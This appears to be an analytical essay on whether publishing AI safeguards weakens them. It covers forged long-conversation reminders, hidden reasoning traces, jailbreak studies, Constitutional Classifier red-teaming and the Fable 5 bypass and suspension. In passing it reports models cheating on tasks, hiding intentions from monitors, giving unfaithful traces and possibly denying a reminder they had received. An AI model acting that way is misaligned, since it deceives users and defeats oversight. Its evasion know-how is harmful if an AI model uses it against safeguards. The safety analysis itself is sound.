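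Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, so Claude can't always tell who wrote the text there. A user could forge a reminder by copying its style and signing it with Anthropic's name. Security engineers would often solve this problem with a key, such as a secret code that only genuine messages carry. Anthropic instead tells Claude that it will never use reminders to reduce Claude's restrictions or to ask Claude to act against its values.

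| | The reminder adds restrictions | The reminder removes restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic wrote it** | Claude follows it when relevant | Anthropic promises never to send one |
| **A user forged it** | The user gets a more cautious reply | Claude can conclude that it is a forgery |

With this rule, Claude doesn't have to work out who wrote a reminder. It can ignore any reminder that would loosen a restriction, however convincing it looks. It can usually follow one that would add a restriction safely, even if the reminder is fake, because the forger has only made Claude less useful to themselves. The rule contains no secrets, so a forger gains nothing by reading it, and in this respect it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without a key.

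The rule works only if Claude applies it correctly, and models sometimes fall for false claims of authority, as Gemini did in Jain and colleagues' contests. It can also be unclear whether an instruction adds a restriction or removes one. A seemingly harmless reminder to keep replies short might lead Claude to leave out a warning. A forged restriction may also affect people other than the forger. For example, a fake warning in a document might make Claude less helpful to everyone who asks about that document.

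The promise also restricts how Anthropic can grant permissions. In its July post on cybersecurity, Anthropic explained that it blocks some legitimate security work because it can't yet limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. If it later wants to tell Claude that a particular user has permission, it can't do so in a reminder without breaking its promise. It would need a channel that users can't write in.

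Anthropic has become slightly more cautious about forged reminders. In April it told Claude to be careful with tagged text in a user's message if the text encouraged Claude to act against its values. From June, the prompts for its newer models told Claude to be careful with any tagged text in a user's message, "especially" if it encouraged this. Too much caution could lead Claude to ignore genuine reminders, because they also appear in the user's message. A user who wanted Claude to disregard a genuine reminder might claim that it was fake.

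Users can still openly argue that a genuine reminder is mistaken, insulting or irrelevant, because the rule about loosening applies only to text that claims to come from Anthropic. Anthropic leaves room for such arguments, at least with the long-conversation reminder, by telling Claude to follow it only when relevant. A user who has read the reminder can answer it point by point.

The user will often be right. The person who asked Claude to check a small program for security flaws might set off a cyber warning, and if they knew about it, they could explain that the program was theirs. But an intruder could give the same explanation. Suppose cyber warnings accompany 1,000 messages, 950 of them from people with honest reasons. If Claude set the warning aside for any plausible story, 950 people would get better answers and 50 would get help they shouldn't have. Keeping the warning secret would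 make it harder for all 1,000 to respond to it, including the 950 honest ones.

Some of Anthropic's other published rules leave less room for argument where a mistake could be very serious. Under the Opus 5 prompts, Claude should decline requests for technical details that would help someone build a weapon, whatever purpose the user gives, and should not reverse a correct refusal because of an emotional appeal. Users who read these rules still have little to argue about, because Claude's decision doesn't depend on believing their story. A reminder to judge the user's intentions is easier to argue with, whether or not the user has seen it.

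**Rewording a message.** A user can also try to reword a message so that the classifier doesn't fire. If this works, Claude gets no reminder, so rules about which reminders to trust make no difference. Knowing the reminder's wording doesn't help the user much here, because they need to know which messages trigger it. They can begin to work this out if they can see in Claude's reasoning each time a reminder arrives.

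Anthropic recognises the danger in at least one area. Its prompt for Fable 5 tells Claude that, when it declines something for child-safety reasons, it should state the principle and leave out "which cues tripped, where the line sits, or what test it applied". The reason it gives is that describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. The instruction covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. Anthropic kept it in the September prompt for Fable 5.1, but the July and November prompts for Opus 5 don't include it. By publishing the instruction, Anthropic lets everyone know that it is withholding these details while still keeping the details themselves private. (How well companies can protect safeguards by hiding the reasoning trace altogether is a separate question.)

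Even if a reworded request doesn't trigger a reminder, Claude still reads it and may refuse. Anthropic sometimes tells Claude to expect rewording. For example, once Fable 5.1 has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it should also decline narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The rule against reproducing lyrics is in the system prompt, so it would still be there if the user started a new conversation.

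The long-conversation reminder is a special case because its trigger is presumably related to length. Users could avoid it by starting a new chat. This would often do no harm, since Claude would begin again with its instructions fresh. But Anthropic also wants Claude to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, and a new chat could hide those signs.

Publishing a reminder's wording therefore probably undermines it less than showing users which of their messages triggered it. The wording helps users argue against the reminder, often for good reasons, but knowing what triggers it helps them avoid it altogether.

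### Declining to discuss a reminder and denying it

Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the details of a trigger private, but Claude can protect them without claiming that no reminder exists. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, which it also uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to share information, including its system prompt, but it should basically never lie to people or actively deceive them, even with statements that are technically true. By this standard, Claude could tell users that it would not discuss a reminder, but it could not knowingly say that there was none.

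Whether Claude broke this rule in May depends on whether the reminder was real and, if so, whether Claude was aware of it when it denied receiving one. If Claude confabulated the reminder, it was right that none had arrived, but wrong if it meant that Anthropic had no such reminders. If the reminder was real but Claude had lost sight of it, the denial was an honest mistake, which Claude could have avoided by saying that it couldn't see a reminder but that Anthropic sometimes sends them. The denial would clearly conflict with the constitution only if Claude was deliberately concealing a real reminder.

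Even then, the reminder might not have told Claude to lie. An instruction not to make users aware of something could mean only that Claude shouldn't bring it up. Claude might have read the instruction too broadly and issued a denial when users asked directly. A company that wants discretion can reduce this risk by telling the model what to say if someone asks.

Denying that the reminders exist is also a poor way to keep them secret. Anthropic's website publishes the names of all six, and a user who can see Claude's reasoning may immediately notice that it contradicts the denial. The user then has less reason to believe what Claude says about its safeguards, even when it is true. If Claude had declined to answer, a later leak would not have made its reply false.

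Refusing to discuss reminders could also reveal them if Claude did so only when it had just received one, because users could treat each refusal as a sign that they had triggered a classifier. To avoid this, Claude would need to give the same answer every time, for example that Anthropic sometimes adds reminders and that Claude can't discuss whether there is one in this conversation. This answer would be true whether or not there was a reminder, and would reveal nothing about the trigger, provided that the reasoning trace didn't reveal it either.

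This would disadvantage honest users, who couldn't find out whether a false alarm had made Claude more cautious. The disadvantage is a little smaller because, under the constitution, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

Claude has much less reason to be guarded about the long-conversation reminder. Anthropic has publicly explained its purpose and published a system prompt with very similar instructions about mental health. If a user asks why Claude has become more critical, Claude can tell them about the reminder without helping anyone misuse it.

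## Whether hiding the reasoning trace protects safeguards

Users learned about the wording of Claude's reminders largely by reading its reasoning trace, so Anthropic might protect the reminders by hiding the trace. Most large AI companies already hide the raw trace, although they rarely give protecting safeguards as their main reason. Hiding it removes one source of information for attackers, but also for honest users and for researchers who want to check how a model behaves.

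### What companies show and why

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its raw reasoning trace from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) mentions user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's thoughts as reasons for showing only a summary, but doesn't mention protection against jailbreaks. Some early users received warnings just for mentioning the trace. Business Insider reported that one man was notified that he had violated the terms of service after telling the model not to mention its reasoning trace.

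Anthropic, by contrast, at first chose to show the trace. It announced in *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would display its reasoning in raw form. It thought this would help people check Claude's answers and let researchers look for contradictions between Claude's reasoning and its replies. But it warned that malicious users might use the trace to plan better jailbreaks, and said it would reconsider the decision for later models. It also encrypted parts of a trace in the rare cases where they contained dangerous material.

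With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to summaries and told customers who needed the full reasoning to contact its sales team. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, no setting now returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models omit it unless the developer asks for it.

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar policy but gives no reason for it. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the opposite policy, under which developers receive the whole trace with the answer. The table compares what developers could get from each company's hosted models in the second half of 2026.

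| Company | What developers can get | Reasons the company has given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, sometimes only after verifying their organisation | Monitoring, user experience, competition and, more recently, preventing copying |
| Anthropic | A summary, by default or on request depending on the model | Preventing misuse, especially copying |
| Google | A summary on request | None in its guide |
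| DeepSeek | The full trace | In an earlier guide, letting users "view, display, and distill it" |

OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose reasoning people can read in full, as a developer noted in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

These companies worry about a form of copying called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

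Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (2026) says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. It adds that a copied model may gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, but it concerns safeguards missing from the copy and doesn't address whether reading Claude's reasoning helps someone defeat Claude's own safeguards.

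### How a trace can reveal a rule

OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and found that this helped the model resist misuse. On a set of difficult prompts that included jailbreaks, o1-preview gave safe replies 93 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the older GPT-4o. But a model that reasons about a rule in writing may restate the rule, and anyone who can see the trace can read it.

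In the earlier example, a user asks whether an intruder could break into a small program. The trace might contain three points: looking for flaws is allowed, writing attack code isn't, and the request seems fine because the user owns the program. The company may already have published the first two. The third would be more useful to an attacker, because it shows which part of the user's story made the request seem acceptable.

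A classifier's rules are less likely to appear in the main model's trace, since that model doesn't normally see them. Hiding the trace therefore mostly protects the rules the main model applies itself and any reminders it receives. OpenAI's safety reasoner, however, writes its own trace as it applies the company's policy. Showing users that trace would probably reveal a lot about the policy to attackers and do little to help anyone check the main model's answer.

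### Whether visible reasoning helps attackers

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-CoT* that jailbreaks exploiting displayed reasoning reduced the refusal rate of OpenAI's reasoning models from about 98 per cent to below 2 per cent in some cases. They asked whether models should display their safety reasoning at all. But o1 showed users only a summary of its reasoning, so hiding the raw trace didn't prevent the attack. The two percentages also compare refusal rates with and without the attack, so they don't measure how much attackers gained from seeing the reasoning.

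Later studies found that attacks could often succeed against models that hide their raw traces. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 94 per cent against both OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, 99 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 per cent against Grok 3 mini. The paper also repeats the warning that a trace can reveal a model's criteria for refusing, but the success rates were already so high that knowing those criteria could raise them only slightly.

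*BrainwashedLLM* (2026) describes jailbreaks that work even though the attacker prepares them without any contact with the target model. Hiding the target's reasoning trace makes no difference to these attacks, because the attacker never sees it while preparing them. The paper cautions against comparing its success rates directly with those of earlier attacks, because the studies used different sets of requests.

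These results show that hiding the trace isn't enough to stop jailbreaks, but a visible trace could still make them quicker or easier to develop. Researchers could test this with the same kind of randomised experiment that would measure the effect of other disclosures, showing some attackers the full trace, some a summary and some only the reply. They could use an open-weight model, which would let them control what each attacker saw, and should count attempts as well as successes.

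Hiding the trace may help more when a safeguard is hard to beat, because each clue matters more. Even then, attackers can learn from other signs. The UK AI Security Institute defeated leading classifiers knowing only whether each message was blocked.

### Whether hidden reasoning stays hidden

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can send that reasoning to the developer's computer in encrypted form, and the developer's program returns it with the next message. The developer can store the encrypted reasoning but can't read it, because only the company that sent it has the key.

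Encryption gives the company a real key in Kerckhoffs's sense, which most AI safeguards lack. But the cipher alone can't keep the trace secret, because the company has to decrypt the trace whenever the model needs it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered hidden reasoning from models made by all three companies without breaking the encryption. They couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, but on 120 programming problems its length was usually close to the amount of reasoning the companies recorded, which suggests that the researchers recovered most of it.

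In some cases the recovered reasoning contained hazardous information even though the model's reply had safely refused the request. Hiding a trace can therefore be a safeguard itself, as well as a way to protect other safeguards. It needs to be much more reliable when it is used to keep dangerous material from users, because anyone who reads dangerous instructions already has them, while someone who reads a rule still has to find a way around it.

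Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their systems. Anthropic now checks that the conversation leading up to a piece of reasoning is unaltered, and on several of its newest models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. OpenAI discards reasoning after certain changes to the conversation, the user or the model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. These checks can inconvenience honest developers. Anthropic warns that programs that insert their own reminders partway through a conversation may need changes.

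Summaries can also reveal what a company wants to hide. Anthropic wants a summary to preserve the key ideas in Claude's reasoning, which may well include a safety rule. The ethics reminder that usize noticed in Claude's trace probably appeared in a summary, since Anthropic had stopped showing raw reasoning by then.

A company could instead show the trace and tell the model to leave sensitive details out of it. Anthropic has tried this for child safety in some of its system prompts. But according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, models aren't very good at controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI sees this limitation as good because a model that can't easily edit its reasoning will also find it harder to hide bad intentions.

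### What honest users and researchers lose

The raw trace might help a person whose request is refused find out whether the model misunderstood it, followed a rule or responded to something else in the conversation. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, an online discussion of McCanna's article, one programmer said that Claude kept refusing to extend part of a program because a line in the project's instructions had led it to treat the code as old and off limits. The programmer thought that a visible trace would have exposed the mistake immediately.

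Others in the discussion didn't miss the raw trace, and one preferred a summary. Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. Willison wrote that the examples Panfilov and colleagues had recovered "were clearly never intended for human consumption". Many users would probably get more from a good summary, but it is less useful as a record. In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, a developer advised others to remember this before promising an audit trail.

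Encrypted reasoning can also put users' secrets at risk. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI models, and they can't check the encrypted parts for private information. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public logs. From genuine user sessions alone, they recovered 62 API keys (passwords for computer programs), 33 ordinary passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some of the private information came from the model's memory, so it didn't appear in what the user had typed. Anthropic's new rule, which lets only linked accounts use a piece of reasoning, should reduce this risk for the models it covers.

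Hiding the reasoning trace deprives outside researchers of one way to check what a model was trying to do. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) examined 24 attempts to mislead a model with planted instructions, 20 of which produced a readable trace. In all 20, the trace showed that the model had noticed the planted text. In the three of these where the attack succeeded, it also showed an intention to follow that text. A fourth attack succeeded but left an empty trace, so the researchers couldn't tell what had happened. The study is very small, but it shows why a monitor may need the reasoning as well as the reply.

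A company can lessen this drawback by showing traces only to trusted researchers, as OpenAI did when it gave the UK's AI Security Institute the safety reasoner's trace. Anthropic could do something similar for researchers who study its reminders.

### What the company's own monitors can see

A company can hide a reasoning trace from users and still read it. OpenAI found that its models often stated their intentions while reasoning, sometimes writing "Let's hack" before they cheated on a task. Another model could read the trace and flag the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and replies.

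Monitoring was part of OpenAI's original case for hiding the reasoning trace from users. OpenAI argued that monitoring the trace is useful only if the model writes freely, so it didn't want to train the trace to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the trace might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see. OpenAI's later experiments supported the case against training the trace, since models penalised for bad thoughts sometimes learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave.

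The argument doesn't require secrecy, though. A company can leave the trace untrained and still show it, if it is willing to let users see strange or embarrassing reasoning. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it did not apply its usual character training to the reasoning and warned users that they might see "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts". Secrecy may still help indirectly, because a company that shows its models' reasoning to millions of people will be more tempted to train it to look better.

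Hiding the trace also doesn't guarantee that the company will avoid grading it during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the systems that scored some recent OpenAI models in training had access to their reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's traces to the system that assigned rewards. It also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. When the public can't see the traces, outsiders are less likely to notice the effects of such errors and depend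 more on the company to report them.

### How far a trace can be trusted

A trace can mislead both users and monitors, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tested this by giving models hints to questions and checking whether those that used the hints acknowledged them in their reasoning. besthub.dev's *Reasoning Models Do Not Always Reveal Their Thoughts*, a write-up of the study, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Further training helped only a little. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

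The study used older models and measured how often they left out a real influence, not how often they described one that didn't exist. Both errors matter to a user trying to work out whether a safeguard has fired. Suppose a company adds a reminder to 100 of every 10,000 messages, and the model mentions the reminder in 25 per cent of those cases but also wrongly mentions one in 1 per cent of the other messages.

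| | Reminder mentioned | Reminder not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Reminder sent** | 25 | 75 |
| **No reminder sent** | 99 | 9,801 |

Only 25 of the 124 mentions, or about 20 per cent, would refer to a real reminder. Most real reminders would also go unmentioned, so a user who saw nothing in the trace couldn't be sure that none had arrived. The numbers are invented, apart from the 25 per cent, which comes from Anthropic's experiment, but they show that when real reminders are rare, even a fairly rare mistake can make a mention weak evidence of one.

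An attacker who uses the trace to look for triggers has the same problem, though repeated attempts can help them separate real triggers from random errors. Honest users are less likely to run such tests. For them, a notice from the system that runs the classifier would be more reliable than the model's account, because that system records whether the classifier fired. Claude's notice about a switch to another model already works this way. Users learn of the switch without seeing the reasoning that a distiller would want to copy.

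## Publicly described classifiers under sustained attack

Anthropic tells Claude users when a classifier has switched them to another model. The notice helps honest users, but attackers can also use it to learn whether their last attempt worked, so the classifier has to withstand repeated attempts. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of whether a classifier can do this, because the company has publicly described their purpose and general design since February 2025 and has offered large rewards to people who get past them.

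### How the classifiers learn and judge

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. (This is not the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude helps write the artificial training examples, which Anthropic then translates into different languages and rewrites in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also includes harmless requests from a contractor so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

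The first version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past it when neither the message nor the reply looked harmful alone. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested attackers could find other methods that did less damage to the model's answers.

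Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. This made attacks harder but needed 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. The final 2026 system reduces the cost by working in two stages, with a probe scoring every exchange first. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

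final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An attacker who fools the second classifier may still fail if the probe's score is high enough. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the trial, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal.

### What attackers managed in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a two-month competition with rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that produced detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

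Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. This result is weaker evidence about determined attackers than the competition is, because the prompts could not be revised after a refusal.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four $55,000 in total.

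Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers once it discovered a flaw. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

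### The 2026 tests

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the reward programme |
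|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The reward programme produced no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't apply to the final system, but it makes that system's record less reassuring, because the same kind of programme had already missed jailbreaks that more expert attackers could find.

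The numbers of flaws are also small. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest design, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together. Testers found 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest design's rate.

The tests differed, though. For the two newest designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the marking schemes. This probably helped attackers. Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks but less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some testers may therefore not have finished or reported partial successes, which would make the newer designs look slightly stronger than they were.

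An attacker's chance of success can be higher than the rate of five flaws per million attempts, because one person may send thousands of messages while developing a jailbreak and can then use it many times. The flaw in the final system took about 30 hours to find, out of 1,736 hours of testing. A serious attacker could easily put in 30 hours, so the safeguard's value depends partly on whether Anthropic would notice the failed attempts and close the account first, which the tests did not measure.

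Cunningham and colleagues also learned that ordinary programming errors in the code around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, so they call for thorough testing of the whole system, not just the classifier.

### What the testers knew

Testers knew the classifiers existed, which is the first of the five levels of disclosure. The questions gave them clear examples of forbidden content, so they also knew part of the rule, which is the second level. They could presumably tell when the system had blocked a message, which is the third.

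The testers knew much less about the fourth level, how the safeguard is built. Anyone could read about the original method, but the paper on the newer designs came out only after the tests. Cunningham and colleagues describe giving testers access to the protected model, practice questions and marking schemes, but don't mention sharing the text of the rules, the classifiers' scores or the thresholds. Testers also had no copy of the weights, the fifth level.

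The results are therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist most attackers who know it is there, know roughly what it blocks and can keep trying. They don't show what would happen if Anthropic published everything. Keeping the thresholds private doesn't guarantee that a classifier will hold, since the UK AI Security Institute's automated attacker beat leading classifiers with no feedback except whether each message was blocked.

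### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous to offer everyone without them. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, initially only to selected organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

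Before the launch, testers in an external reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours on the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. It therefore also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

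Anthropic made one exception to its policy of telling users when a safeguard fired. It hid its limits on developing competing models, but dropped this exception within days. Its explanation appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic wrote, and making them robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and ready sooner. It had thus used secrecy in place of some of the work of making a safeguard robust, and it later called this the wrong trade-off.

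Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and posted screenshots and what was allegedly its system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that persuading the model to continue after it refuses, a familiar weakness of language models, is different from defeating the separate classifiers. This distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

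A report from Amazon had far greater consequences. On 11 June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials that the company's researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had requested the tests, and also mentioned reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access to the model.

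Just after 5 p.m. the next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. By its account, the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would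 essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a later account in Fortune (2026). A senior official also said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The Decoder reported complaints about a "lack of seriousness" and cited a source who thought that the wider relationship between Anthropic and the government may have mattered more than the security risk.

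Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert, to read the Amazon report, and she sided with Anthropic. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Other critics argued in an open letter, covered by Fortune (2026), that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) at superhuman levels since the previous year.

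When the dispute ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail that Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

This supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't quite support the company's description of the results as routine defensive work, because the list of cyber uses Anthropic published after the return includes exploit development among the things Fable 5 should block. The bypass therefore seems to have defeated a safeguard, even if the immediate harm was slight. The government's position also has a gap, because an administration official told Axios that they did not consider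 other models national security threats, although Anthropic found that several could do everything in the report. The official's view would make more sense if the same technique could have unlocked abilities in Fable 5 that those models lack, but Anthropic says it exposed none.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An official told Axios that the heads of several agencies gradually approved the changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement that officials had worked closely with Anthropic to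 "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The 99 per cent figure is for a technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different technique with the same purpose. But the repair does show how quickly a company can update a hosted safeguard, since Fable 5 was back with its new classifier less than three weeks after the order. Anthropic said that the new classifier would also wrongly flag more requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences honest users.

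The case offers little evidence that openness caused the problem. Published accounts don't suggest that Amazon's researchers needed inside knowledge of the classifiers. If Moussouris is right about the prompts, someone who knew nothing about the safeguard could have written them.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic described in much more detail what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. It divides cyber uses into four categories.

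| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow much of it, but still block a large fraction |
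| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying past flaws | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" activities are those that both attackers and defenders carry out. The user who wants to know whether an intruder could break into a small program would probably fall into the low-risk category. A request for help fixing a flaw they already knew about would be benign. A request for a working exploit would be high-risk, even if they owned the program.

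Some of the boundaries depend on what other models can do. Finding a very obscure flaw counts as high-risk if only Fable 5 can do it and low-risk once other widely available models can. Users, including attackers, may not know in advance how obscure a flaw is, so they can't always tell from the rule whether the classifier will allow their question.

Anthropic also explained why its classifiers block so many harmless requests. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably safe, and calls this extra range the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and nearly all harmful ones score above 70. If it blocks only scores above 70, an attacker can get through by rewording a request to lower its score from 75 to 65. If it blocks everything above 50, the attacker has to lower the score by at least 25 points, but honest users whose requests score between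 50 and 70 are blocked too.

The margin can work even when attackers know about it. They must still get a harmful request past it, and many small successes will yield only the harmless material inside it. Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. Knowing the exact threshold would help attackers more, particularly if they could also see the score of each attempt, because they could then tell which changes brought them closer.

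Fable 5's margin was larger than that of any earlier Claude model. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent of queries flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. But it suggests how much inconvenience a company may accept when it expects strong attacks on a publicly described classifier.

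Anthropic did not publish the text of the rules used to train the cyber classifiers, the scores at which they fire or the numerical width of the margin. Users can learn only that the safeguard exists, broadly what it blocks and how it works, and whether it fired on their request. The four categories are far less specific than the word-for-word list that helped attackers in Uber's experiment. They are probably also more useful to honest users than a threshold would be, since a programmer can use the advice that fixing a known flaw is acceptable but can do little with a number.

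Anthropic has promised selected government partners early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that these partners can test them independently. Other researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws.

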